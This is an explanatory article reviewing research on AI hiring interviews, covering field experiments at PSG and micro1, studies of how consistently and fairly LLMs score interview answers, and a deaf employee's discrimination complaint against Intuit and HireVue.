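The experiment is good evidence that an AI can interview applicants at least as usefully as recruiters working from the same guide. It provides no evidence about AI scoring, because the AI asked the questions and recruiters evaluated the answers. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* therefore overstates the research when it summarises it as showing that AI agents "do a better job than humans of detecting hiring-relevant signals".

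The experiment covers one recruitment company, one country and one kind of work. Call-centre work is mostly talking on the phone, so a phone interview samples the job itself, which it wouldn't do for a programmer or a nurse. The applicants were mostly in their twenties, and many were used to switching between employers. The interview guide is closer to a checklist than to an in-depth interview, and several of its topics, such as pay, commute and start date, need little more than a clear question and an accurate record of the answer. An AI's advantage in consistency may be smaller where the interviewer has to judge which answers deserve a follow-up.

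Jabarian and Henkel state that PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish, and that neither had a conflict of interest during the study. On August 1, 2025, after the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post as PSG's Chief AI Economist, along with a renewed five-year partnership that gives access to future data and experiments. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* describes the experiment as the first of many. Jabarian also had funding from a Google Cloud research programme. The PSG post matters even though it is unpaid, because continued access to a company's data is valuable to a researcher and PSG benefits from a favourable result.

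The main protection against bias is the plan Jabarian and Henkel (2025) registered on the day the experiment began, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*. It listed offers, job starts and retention among the outcomes, so the researchers could not have picked these afterwards because the results looked good. The plan didn't include the analyses of test scores, because the researchers did not yet know whether PSG would share the scores. The findings on how recruiters weighed the interview against the tests, and on who chose the AI, are therefore more exploratory than the main results.

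## micro1's AI interviews of software developers

The recruitment platform micro1 sells an AI interviewer called Zara, which questions software developers, rates their skills and sends recruiters a report. At PSG, the software only asked the questions, and recruiters judged the answers. Aka and colleagues ran two field experiments on micro1's platform, with real vacancies, to test whether the report helps recruiters choose better candidates.

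### The interview and the report

The platform turns the employer's job description into a list of skills and an interview plan. The interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task for technical jobs. An LLM rates the transcript and the code to produce the skill ratings and total score that recruiters see. The report also includes a proctoring score, which estimates the probability that the applicant did not cheat. micro1's product page, *Meet Zara*, lists time limits, video data and movement between browser tabs among the checks on cheating.

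Zara has not always run on the same model. Yazdani, Mahajan and Ansari (2025), in *Zara*, describe a system that runs mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Anthropic's *micro1 transforms technical recruiting with Claude* reports more than 3,000 interviews a day using Claude. The larger of the two experiments took applications around January 2025, so its results may not hold for the version employers buy now.

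### Recruiters with and without the report

For the first experiment, the researchers advertised four jobs on LinkedIn, for engineers in frontend development, quality assurance, machine learning and data. Of the 4,323 people who applied, 1,108 completed the AI interview, and only these entered the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each of them either to a recruiter who saw the résumé and a résumé score, which measures how well the résumé's keywords match the job, or to a recruiter who also saw the AI report. Each recruiter drew up a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviewed the people on the shortlists without knowing which kind of recruiter had chosen them.

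The manager passed 46 percent of the people recruiters chose with the report and 29 percent of those they chose without it, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. Dropout can't explain the gap, because everyone in the experiment had finished the AI interview. Recruiters with the report chose people with weaker résumé scores and stronger AI ratings, and the gap widened when the researchers held résumés constant. So the recruiters seem to have learned something from the report that wasn't in the résumés.

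The percentages are consistent with about 29 of 63 finalists passing when recruiters had the report, and 22 of 77 when they didn't. If those counts are right, recruiters with the report found seven more acceptable people while sending the manager 14 fewer finalists.

The gap has a standard error of 8.5 points, which is roughly how far the estimate would typically land from the truth if the researchers repeated the experiment with new applicants. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the report could be adding anything from about 1 point to about 34. It probably helps, but the experiment can't show whether it helps a little or a lot.

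The standard error may also be too small. Each recruiter worked only with the report or only without it. If the recruiters who saw the report happened to be better judges of developers, the result would look the same as an effect of the report. Having every recruiter work in both conditions would have removed this doubt.

### Nineteen passes against twelve

The second experiment tested the AI interview in an ordinary hiring process for a junior frontend engineer. The researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants to either the usual résumé screening (8,957) or an invitation to the AI interview (25,536).

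About 5,560 people completed the interview, and 286 passed. To pass, an applicant needed at least a Mid-level rating in soft skills and in all three technical skills, a proctoring score of 70 percent or more, and two years of relevant experience. Recruiters then removed anyone they thought had cheated, for instance by using other tabs or leaving the video off, and chose 35 finalists. In the other group, recruiters chose 35 finalists using the application materials and the résumé score.

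The hiring manager, who again did not know which group each finalist came from, passed 19 of the 35 from the AI group and 12 of the 35 from the résumé group. micro1's *Better Together* (July 2025) reported pass rates of 54 and 34 percent, without a standard error, and that interviewers needed 44 percent fewer interviews to find someone they could hire. The raw pass rates imply a smaller reduction, 37 percent, from 2.9 interviews per pass to 1.8.

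The gap is 20 points with a standard error of 11.8, so the plausible range runs from about −3 to 43 points. In a permutation test, which randomly divides the 31 passes and 39 failures into two groups of 35, the groups differ by seven passes or more about 15 percent of the time. That share is the p-value, which is well above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The same test on the approximate counts from the first experiment gives about 4 percent.

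Calculating from the standard error gives a lower p-value for the second experiment, about 9 percent, but this is still above the 5 percent threshold. An earlier version of the paper nevertheless marked the 20-point gap as significant at the 5 percent level. In that version, adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raised the estimate to 26 points with a standard error of 12, which does meet the threshold. But an estimate that moves six points after adjusting for a few background facts about 70 people isn't very stable.

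The estimates from the two experiments are in the same direction. Their average, weighted by precision, is about 18 points, with a standard error of 7. This average treats them as measurements of a single effect, but they don't measure quite the same thing, because the second experiment also changed who was in the pool and how recruiters went through it.

Some of the 20 points may not come from the AI's ratings. An employer could apply the rule about two years' experience to résumés, without an interview. The pass rates also count finalists who missed the final interview as failures. People who have already spent 40 minutes on an application are probably more likely to turn up, so attendance could explain part of the gap.

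The AI group also had nearly three times as many applicants, and the best 35 people in a larger pool tend to be better. Aka and colleagues simulated the effect of pool size and found that it could account for 4.5 points if applicants' quality were normally distributed. With the actual résumé scores it had no effect, because one applicant in eight had the top score, so both groups could fill all 35 places with top scorers.

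Those ties suggest that the AI interview was compared with a weak screening method. The résumé score counts keywords, which applicants can copy from the advert, and it could not separate more than a thousand people in the résumé group. A better résumé score might have narrowed the gap. In the American experiment by Avery and colleagues, a commercial résumé score predicted whether applicants got new jobs nearly as well as the AI interview score.

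micro1 advertises much larger gains to customers. Its product page promises a human interview pass rate five times as high, and Anthropic's account of the product says that the rate at Deel, a payroll company, rose from 10 to 50 percent. In both experiments the pass rate was about 1.6 times as high with the AI interview. Deel's figure compares one period with another, so other changes in its hiring could have contributed, and a starting rate of 10 percent left far more room for improvement than 34 percent did.

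Two of the researchers, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, work at micro1, so it matters that the hiring managers did not know which group each candidate came from. This protects well against bias in the pass rates but not in the choice of comparison, and the keyword score was also micro1's.

A higher pass rate in the final interview means that managers conduct fewer interviews for each hire. It doesn't mean that the people they hire are better at the job, since applicants from every group must meet the same standard in that interview to get an offer, and Aka and colleagues did not observe anyone's work.

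### Skills on the résumé and in the interview

The report may help recruiters mainly by checking what applicants write about themselves. Résumés in the second experiment listed 23 skills on average. About 21 percent of the people who completed the AI interview had listed at least one of the three required skills (React, JavaScript and CSS, which are used to build web pages) but were rated Not Familiar, the lowest rating, in it. For 7.5 percent, this happened with all three. A separate check of 720 earlier applicants gave nearly the same overall figure, 21.6 percent.

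micro1 describes these as skills that the conversation proved the applicants lacked. That goes too far, because someone can know React and explain it badly, and speech recognition can garble a good explanation. In the earlier version of the paper, the mismatches were more common among applicants from poorer countries. People there may exaggerate more, perhaps because a remote job is worth more to them, but the software may also have understood them less well.

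The independent expert, who could not see the AI's ratings, made the same yes-or-no judgment as the AI 96.1 percent of the time. They agreed on all 60 applicants for React, 56 for JavaScript, and 57 for HTML and CSS. Yes-or-no judgments often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was still high, at 1.00 for React, 0.87 for JavaScript, and 0.90 for HTML and CSS. But according to the paper's appendix, the expert worked from transcripts. If so, a transcription error would have misled both the expert and the AI.

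That agreement doesn't cover the passing cutoff, which was between Junior and Mid-level. Outsiders can't inspect how the software separates the two levels, because micro1 keeps the scoring prompts secret.

To study where the AI report is most useful, the researchers also analyzed past data on 4,372 people who had applied for 183 roles and had completed both an AI interview and a final interview with a person. Using half of these applicants, they trained one model to predict who would pass the final interview from ordinary information about the applicant and the role, and another that also used the AI report. They tested both models on the other half.

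The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who passed than to a randomly chosen person who failed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Roles | AUC without the AI report | AUC with the AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Other | 0.78 | 0.86 |

For junior roles, the model ordered 62% of pairs correctly without the report and 79% with it. The gain for other roles was less than half as large. This makes sense because people early in their careers have little on their résumés. Both experiments concerned junior technical jobs, so Aka and colleagues treat their results as the upper end of what an AI interview can deliver.

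The AUC figures could partly reflect the AI report's influence on hiring managers, if managers in the historical data read the report before they met the applicant. The experiments avoid this problem because managers did not see the report.

### The people who never finished

About 75 percent of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it. Many of them had probably put very little effort into applying. Fortune reports that LinkedIn received an average of 11,000 applications a minute in June 2025.

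The people who dropped out were similar to those who stayed. Résumé quality, education, experience and gender together explain less than 1 percent of the variation in who finished. Men were one to two percentage points less likely to drop out than women, and ten extra years of experience was associated with a dropout rate three or four percentage points higher. Once the researchers accounted for these characteristics, a model's prediction of whether someone would have passed the interview did not help explain who dropped out. There is therefore little sign that weak applicants were screening themselves out.

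Five months later, the researchers looked up about 3,460 applicants from both groups on LinkedIn to see who had reported a new job.

| Applicants invited to the AI interview | Share with a new job |
|---|---|
| Did not complete the interview | 16% |
| Completed it and failed | 21% |
| Completed it and passed | 23% |
| Chosen as finalists | 41% |

People who finished the interview, even those who failed it, were more likely to find a job than people who did not finish. Aka and colleagues think finishing shows how seriously someone is looking for work. That is plausible, since a person who is content in their current job might apply on a whim and then ignore a request for 40 minutes. Employers may well want to know how serious an applicant is, but some of the gain in the second experiment could then come from applicants' motivation rather than the AI's ratings. The researchers say their groups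 of finalists are too small to separate the two.

Passing the interview, however, made almost no difference to finding a job. The gap between 21 and 23 percent could easily be chance. This is a disappointing result for micro1's pass mark, since Avery and colleagues' AI scores weakly predicted new jobs. The finalists' rate was much higher, at 41 percent, but that is only about 14 people, and some of them may have taken the job that the experiment was filling.

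### Who pays for the screening

The 5,560 people who completed the interview spent 40 minutes each on it, about 3,700 hours in total. About 95 percent of them did not pass. Applicants in the other group spent a few minutes uploading a résumé.

The earlier version of the paper estimates that filling 35 vacancies would take recruiters about 82 hours with the AI interview and 160 without it, which saves about $4,300 at $55 an hour. Applicants would spend more than 45 hours for each hour that recruiters save. The estimated saving depends on the pass rates of 54 and 34 percent and is as uncertain as they are, but the applicants' hours are documented.

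Applicants who fail can get feedback, but only if they request it. Of the 4,820 people who failed interviews over three days, 10.7 percent did so, according to Yazdani and colleagues. The prompt that generates the feedback, which micro1 has published, instructs the model to use "sugar-coated" language, avoid ratings such as junior or senior, and never assume that the applicant lacks experience. An applicant rated Not Familiar with React may therefore read only that they could have explained it better. They must wait 30 days before taking another interview on the same skills.

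## Tests of whether the same answers get the same score

Most scoring prompts are secret, so outsiders can check whether a score is stable by signing up for a product and submitting test interviews, as journalists did in 2021, or by testing the general LLMs that many products now run on.

### Glasses, a bookshelf and an interview in German

In February 2021, Bavarian Broadcasting, a public broadcaster in Munich, published a test of Retorio, a local company whose software rated applicants' personalities from video. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, wearing glasses or changing the background could change a person's rating. Glasses and bookshelves don't indicate how well someone would do a job, so any effect they have on the rating is an error.

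Retorio's co-founder, Christoph Hohenberger, responded in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (July 2021). He said he didn't know the details of the broadcaster's methods, and that the software assists people and is not an automatic filter. This defends how employers use the rating but not the rating itself. One customer told the magazine that he treated the rating as one data point among many, but doing so doesn't correct any error in it.

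The magazine also tested two other products by having its reporter Hilke Schellmann apply for an invented office job. One of them, Curious Thing, interviewed her by phone and rated her English 8.5 out of 9. She then took the interview again, answering every question by reading aloud a Wikipedia entry in German, and the software rated her English 6 out of 9. She repeated the German interview and got 6 again.

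The other product, MyInterview, rated her German reading a 73 percent match for the job, which put her in the top half of the test applicants. Its speech recognition had transcribed the German as English nonsense beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up". Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the algorithm had inferred her personality traits from her voice instead of her words. If so, what applicants said had little effect on their scores. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, said employers can't use intonation as hiring data. Han Xu, Curious Thing's co-founder, said nobody had tested the company's system in German before and called the result valuable.

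These few interviews with one applicant show that neither product could detect when an answer made no sense, but they can't show how often the products went wrong. A current LLM would probably recognize such a garbled transcript, so this failure should be rarer now.

Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019), in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, tested IBM's Watson Personality Insights on many more people. Watson estimated personality from text, and other companies built it into their software. IBM had trained it to predict Twitter users' answers to a personality questionnaire from their tweets, and its predictions had an average correlation of .33 with those answers. The researchers collected videos of 177 people talking for a few minutes each about something personal, and Watson scored 166 of the transcripts. The speakers also filled in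 a personality questionnaire, and three doctoral students rated their personalities from the videos.

| Trait | Watson's correlation with the speaker's own rating | Watson's correlation with observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .06 | .07 |
| Openness | .18 | .08 |
| Conscientiousness | .05 | .01 |
| Agreeableness | .17 | .20 |
| Neuroticism | −.20 | −.41 |

The people whom observers judged most anxious tended to get Watson's lowest neuroticism scores. Watson's neuroticism and conscientiousness scores also had a positive correlation of .70, although people who call themselves conscientious usually call themselves less neurotic. Participants told personal stories rather than answering job questions, so the study is only indirect evidence about hiring. Still, a model that worked tolerably on tweets was nearly useless on speech, and companies that score interviews with a general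 LLM are also using a model outside the setting it was built for.

### Scoring the same answer twice

An LLM generates its rating one piece of text at a time, with some randomness in the choice of each piece. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Even at a temperature of zero, hosted models can give different results from run to run because of how the hardware groups and processes requests, according to *Should AI Assess Job Candidates?*, a blog post by Bryq, a company that sells hiring tests. The post adds that engineers at Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 how to remove this variation, though doing so reduces performance.

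*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) measured how much AI models' scores vary for the same interview answers. The researchers took ten common interview questions, each with one model answer, from a popular online collection of interview advice. They asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to act as an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon and rate each answer for a mid-level or senior software job. The scale had five steps (No Hire, Leaning No Hire, Leaning Hire, Hire, Strong Hire). They set the temperature as low as each model allowed and ran each combination 10 to 50 times in March 2026, producing 4,600 ratings.

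The paper's main measure was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in a model's ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs. It ranged from .85 for GPT-5.4-pro to .16 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper says that only one model met its pass mark of .75, but its own table shows three, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 just above .75.

A reliability figure can be low because a model's ratings change between runs or because they hardly differ between answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings changed so often that, in its worst session, only one answer in ten got the same rating on every run. GPT-5.4-mini also had a low figure, .34, but its ratings seldom changed. It rated almost every answer Leaning Hire, so an applicant it scored twice would probably get the same rating both times, and nearly every other applicant would get that rating too.

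The share of answers that got the same rating on every run may also make the cheaper models look worse than they are, because the researchers ran most of them up to 50 times and the expensive ones 10 times. A model that gives its usual rating 95 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of giving it on all 10 runs, but only an 8 percent chance of giving it on all 50.

The prompt also affects how LLMs score answers. In the study of research interviews described earlier, rewording the instructions slightly lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLMs agreed best with human raters on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10. Bryq cites an experiment comparing answers side by side, in which changing the order of two answers was enough to make the weaker one win on 66 of 80 questions. An employer that asks an LLM which of two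 applicants did better should therefore ask in both orders.

### Changing the model

The nine models in the interview audit agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .52, below the .667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. The audit emphasizes that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro ranked the ten answers very differently, with a correlation of .31 for senior jobs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from rival companies, correlated at .87. However, the closest pair was two Gemini models, at .94. Because the models ranked only ten answers, the true correlation behind the .31 could be anywhere from about −.4 to .8.

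There is firmer evidence that some models are harsher than others. GPT-5.4-pro always rated the answers about tough feedback and conflict with a colleague "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always rated them "Leaning Hire". On every question, the average rating from the companies' flagship models was no higher than the average from their lightweight models, and overall it was 0.31 points lower.

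*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that models differ widely in how harshly they rate the same responses, though the responses were to work tasks, not interview questions. Workers in the relevant occupations judged 61.1 percent of the responses acceptable, while the models' figures ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent, with a median of 43.9. Combining several runs or several models still left ratings 1.3 to 1.5 points below the workers' on average, since averaging removes random variation but not a bias that the runs or models share.

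If a seller changes the model behind its product and the employer keeps the same pass mark, the pass rate could change sharply even if the applicants are no different. Employers that rank applicants and take the top 20 are better protected, as long as the new model keeps roughly the same order.

*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a university team that used LLMs to score applications to an undergraduate research programme. The team found that a few examples scored by people were enough to align the model with the programme's standards, but it had to revisit the examples when the model version changed. The models the team compared disagreed most about the weaker applicants. Scoring became more consistent when the rubric defined each level by behaviour that a reader could observe.

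### Ratings that bunch together

In the interview audit, 77.2 percent of all ratings were Leaning Hire, 14.0 percent were Leaning No Hire, 8.4 percent were Hire, and 0.43 percent were Strong Hire. No model gave a rating of No Hire. If an employer got the same spread from 1,000 applicants, 772 would have the same rating, and the employer would need another way to choose among them.

The researchers call this "scale collapse" and conclude that the five-step scale works like a two-step one. Their data can't show that, because each question had only one answer, and all ten answers came from a collection of good examples. An experienced human interviewer might also have rated most of them in the middle. Showing that a model uses too little of the scale requires answers of varying quality, along with human ratings for comparison, and this audit had neither. The data also don't support its claim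 that identical answers received ratings two steps apart on different types of question, because the answers differed too.

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared LLM and human ratings of essays on a scale from 1 to 6. Every model's ratings were less spread out than the human ratings. Essays that people rated 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays that people rated 1 got 2.15. The median model gave a matching score to only 3 percent of the 72 essays that people rated 5 or 6.

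In the same study, human ratings correlated with essay length at .73 and the LLMs' ratings at .42. If this carries over to interviews, LLMs may favour talkative applicants less than the older interview-scoring models did, and perhaps less than people do.

Compression does the most harm at the top and bottom of the scale. The model may rate almost nobody outstanding or very low, which makes it hard for an employer to interview only the best applicants or reject only the worst. Sellers could stretch the scores afterwards to fill the scale, but that can't separate applicants who have tied.

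### When an answer is too thin to score

Some answers don't contain enough information for a fair rating. An applicant who describes fixing a software fault without mentioning tests may still have run them. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) studied how often automated scoring makes a decision anyway.

Alsayed compared four methods of deciding whether to advance an applicant, reject them or defer the decision, using 540 answers that GPT-5.4-mini wrote to interview questions for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. For each question, the model wrote one answer that showed competence, one that showed bad practice and one that left out the information needed to tell, then worded each in three ways. The simplest method averaged scores from 1 to 4 on three criteria, advanced anyone at 3 or above, rejected anyone at 1.5 or below and deferred the rest. Another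 labelled the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient, and the other two added checks to those labels.

The table gives the results for the 216 answers in the final test.

| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that differed from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 154 | 3 |
| Evidence labels | 200 | 9 |
| Labels, with a check that quotations appear in the answer | 195 | 8 |
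| The same, with a check that all three wordings get one decision | 184 | 7 |

The average-score method made the fewest mistakes but deferred 62 answers. The reference judgments called for deferral in only 22 cases, so at least 40 of those answers contained enough information for a decision. The evidence labels led to too few deferrals. Seven of their nine disagreements with the reference judgments involved answers designed to lack information, and in six of these the model advanced the applicant, apparently inferring competence that the answers didn't show.

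Rewording an answer sometimes changed the decision. In an earlier batch, Alsayed tested 27 groups of three answers. The answers in each group had the same reference decision, and an AI annotator had judged them equivalent. Average scoring gave all three answers the same decision in 23 groups, and evidence labels did so in 25. In one group, about an online shop's duplicate orders, the model advanced one answer and rejected the other two.

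The consistency check was meant to catch such cases, but of the 11 additional answers it deferred in the final test, ten had received decisions that matched the reference. Each of the ten came from a group of three wordings, of which the model had advanced two and deferred one. Rewording an answer was therefore more likely to make the model defer than to reverse its decision.

The answers and judgments in this experiment all came from AI models. The same family of models wrote the answers and most of the reference judgments, so the two may share blind spots, and no human expert checked the references. The experiment is better evidence of how the methods differ than of how accurate any of them is.

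What happens to a deferred applicant depends on the employer. A live AI interviewer could ask about the missing information during the interview. After a one-way interview, a person has to follow up, and if nobody does, the applicant is effectively rejected.

### Accent, names and "I think"

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate transcripts of recorded interviews from 100 job seekers in the UK and Ireland and 100 in India. They replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. Both groups answered questions from the same pool. The Indian transcripts scored lower on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling, the four qualities rated. Part of the gap was associated with differences in vocabulary, sentence length and readability, but some remained after the researchers controlled for these.

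This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because the two groups gave different answers. The Indian participants were all university students aged 18 to 23, while half of the others were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe. The researchers also transcribed the recordings with a small version of OpenAI's Whisper, which may have made more errors on Indian accents. Having human interviewers rate the same transcripts would help separate real differences in the answers from bias in the models.

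Their other experiment held the answers constant and changed only the name in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region. The scores did not change significantly. A name by itself therefore had little effect on how these two models scored answers, though the way people speak may still affect the scores.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with answers that had the same content but hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven LLMs rated the answers on a five-point scale, in 20 mock interviews of ten questions for each style. Every model scored the direct answers higher. They averaged 3.28 and the hedged answers 2.61, so hedging lowered the score by about 20 percent. (The abstract gives the drop as 25.6 percent, which is close to how much higher the direct answers scored than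 the hedged ones.) Applicants who hedged also did worse in the models' final hiring decisions. Three methods of correcting the bias narrowed the gap overall, but in some models it remained or widened.

The researchers present this as a possible source of sex discrimination, because women hedge more than men in interviews. But the difference they cite is small: 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men, or about half a hedge in a 300-word answer. The experiment compared answers full of hedges with answers that had none, so it found a far larger score gap than hedging would create between the average woman and the average man. And in the American hiring experiment, the commercial scoring tool rated women higher than men. The effect of hedging is a greater concern for individuals of either sex who hedge a lot.

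The penalty is also not necessarily an error. An interviewer could reasonably find "I think we cut costs by a tenth" less convincing than the same claim without "I think". The experiment had no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether the models penalize such hedging more than people do.

The models in these tests, including the nine in the interview audit, are older than the latest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current models. The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them, and because an employer's product may still run on an older model.

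### Exaggeration and borrowed answers

Even if a system always gives the same answers the same score, an applicant's score can depend on whether they think an algorithm or a person is assessing them, because they may change their answers to suit the assessor. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse, 2026) reports research with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought an algorithm was assessing them emphasized their analytical side and played down qualities such as empathy and creativity. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) describes a simulation in which more than a quarter of those who met a strict cut-off for logical thinking under AI assessment would have missed it under a human assessor.

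Studies disagree on whether AI leads to more outright faking. *Do job candidates fake to AI* (2025) found that people were more inclined to fake when the interviewer was an AI, because of their beliefs about its ability to catch them. *Comparing job applicant deception*, a study of 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers, found less deception in recorded interviews than in live ones, and less extensive invention when AI helped with the assessment. Both results can be right, because the first study measured intentions and the second relied on people's reports of past interviews. It is hard to invent a story in front of a camera when nobody responds to it, and people may also under-report their own deception.

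Software may be worse than people at noticing exaggeration. In a study described in the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, an AI evaluator scored applicants who stretched the truth as highly as those who honestly described the same qualifications. Human evaluators who watched the videos generally marked the exaggerators down. Explaining to applicants how the AI would evaluate them reduced the exaggeration. Human interviewers also had difficulty detecting deception in the study of 144 pairs.

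Reading out an AI-written answer is a different problem, because the words may be accurate and fluent but not the applicant's own. In the Greenhouse survey of hiring managers, 32 percent had caught applicants reading from AI-written scripts and 18 percent had encountered deepfakes, according to the hiring company Braintrust. These figures cover only cases that managers detected or thought they had detected. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* describes tools that generate responses during the call itself. One-way interviews are easier to prepare for than live AI interviews with follow-ups because their questions never change, though a tool that can answer the first question can probably answer the follow-up too.

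Alsayed's experiment suggests how well AI-written answers might score. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 72 answers meant to show competence, and the evidence-label method reached a decision on all of them and agreed with the reference every time. The decision was presumably to advance in nearly every case. A scorer that reads only the transcript cannot identify who wrote the words, so the proctoring software has to detect such answers.

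### From general models to products

Researchers' tests of general LLMs don't apply directly to commercial products. The interview audit used a single short prompt that didn't define Hire or Leaning Hire. A seller can describe in detail what each score means, average several runs, fix the model version and check the scores against human ratings, which might make its product much more consistent than the audit suggests. The tool in the American hiring experiment, for instance, did not cluster its scores.

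Some products don't use an LLM for scoring. Östgren (2026), in *Deterministic AI vs LLMs in hiring*, argues that LLMs are a poor choice for it, though the article is partly an advertisement because it appeared on the site of Hubert, which sells AI interviews. HireVue's weighted sum always gives the same transcript the same score, so the retest correlation of .72 that Liff and colleagues found is below 1 because applicants' two interviews differed.

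An employer could test a product without the seller's prompts by submitting the same 50 recorded answers twice, a month apart, and counting how many applicants pass one time and fail the other. It could add a few answers reworded by hand, some written by a chatbot, and one read aloud in German. The seller would have to allow the test, and the employer would have to repeat it whenever the model changed.

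## A deaf employee's complaint against Intuit and HireVue

Software that scores a transcript depends on speech recognition, which makes far more mistakes with some people's speech than with others'. This is the technical claim behind a discrimination complaint against HireVue and Intuit, the American company that sells TurboTax, by a deaf Intuit employee known publicly as D.K. She is a Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. On March 19, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Colorado branch, the legal non-profit Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum filed the complaint for her with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). HireVue replied that no AI had assessed her interview.

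### What D.K. alleges

No agency or court is known to have ruled on the facts. The account below is D.K.'s side, taken from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* and D.K.'s article *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace* (2025).

D.K. began working for Intuit in late 2019, answering customers' tax questions during tax season. She did well on every measure except an automated check of how closely she followed her scripts. After a meeting with her manager, she learned that the software did not recognise some of her words because of her accent. Intuit did not change the measure and moved her from phone calls to text chat. In 2021 it promoted her to a role supporting about 400 customer-support staff. In 2023 she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

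In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, she applied to become a seasonal manager, and on June 21 Intuit invited her to a HireVue video interview. She asked for a trained person to type live captions. Intuit answered that HireVue had subtitles she could switch on. She found no such option when she started the interview, so she used Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made mistakes, especially with complicated words. (Elsewhere in the complaint, and in her article, she says that only some of the content lacked subtitles.) The assessment took about three hours and included about a dozen video questions, mostly about management problems such as an employee who turns up late.

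Intuit rejected her on August 13. Six weeks later she received an email advising her to give more concise answers, adapt her style to different audiences, project confidence and "practice active listening".

Some of the most important allegations are inferences. D.K. believed that HireVue's software had generated the feedback email, based on its return address and generic wording. But Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a summary by her lawyers, describes the email as coming from Intuit. The ACLU argues that she "likely" got a lower score because she is deaf and Indigenous, but cites no score. D.K. asked for her personnel file in October 2024, and by the time of the complaint Intuit had given her very little of it.

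### What the companies say

Both companies responded through HR Dive, a trade news site. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, called the complaint "entirely without merit" and said it rested on a wrong assumption about the technology. "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment," he said. He also said that HireVue's psychologists and data scientists continually research race, ability and other protected characteristics. Intuit's spokesperson also called the allegations entirely without merit and said, "We provide reasonable accommodations to all candidates."

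The two statements do not dispute that D.K. interviewed on HireVue's platform or that Intuit turned her down, but they do not explain what happened to the captions or who wrote the feedback.

If Friedman is right, the argument about AI scoring fails for this interview, because employers can also use HireVue just to record answers for people to watch. The captioning claim would still stand. An applicant misled by a bad caption may give a good answer to a different question, and a human reviewer could easily conclude that she hadn't listened, so the advice about active listening doesn't show that software scored her. The agencies can ask Intuit for the interview's settings and its record of who or what rated the answers, which would show whether software did.

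### Where the complaint stands

No finding, settlement or lawsuit had become public by early December 2026, but the case may have closed without public notice, since the EEOC keeps charges confidential. *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*, a guide to the case by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the usual steps. The agencies investigate and, if they find cause, may try to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, the employee can sue within 90 days of receiving a "right to sue" letter.

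D.K.'s federal race claim has probably stalled. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Her race claim alleges this kind of discrimination, since it concerns the software's unequal effect. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a worker who sued the agency after it dismissed her charge under this policy. D.K.'s charge also covers Intuit's failure to provide captions, which is a separate ground under disability law, and the federal policy doesn't bind Colorado's agency.

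The ACLU has since made a similar argument in California, where in October 2026 it asked the state's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria, another seller of hiring tests. The complaint is mainly about a test in which applicants interpret facial expressions, but the ACLU (2026) also objects that Criteria's AI video interviewing may work worse for disabled people, people with accents, and Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers.

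### One wrong word in twenty

Suppose an interviewer asks what an applicant would do about a customer whose tax refund is late. The applicant answers:

"I apologise for the delay, check the file with her, and tell her that we can't promise a refund date."

The recogniser misses the *t* in "can't", so the transcript reads "we can promise a refund date". An honest employee now appears to make promises the company can't keep. One wrong word in a 20-word answer is a word error rate of 5 percent, about what the best English systems achieve. Dropping "the" before "file" would have given the same error rate without changing the meaning.

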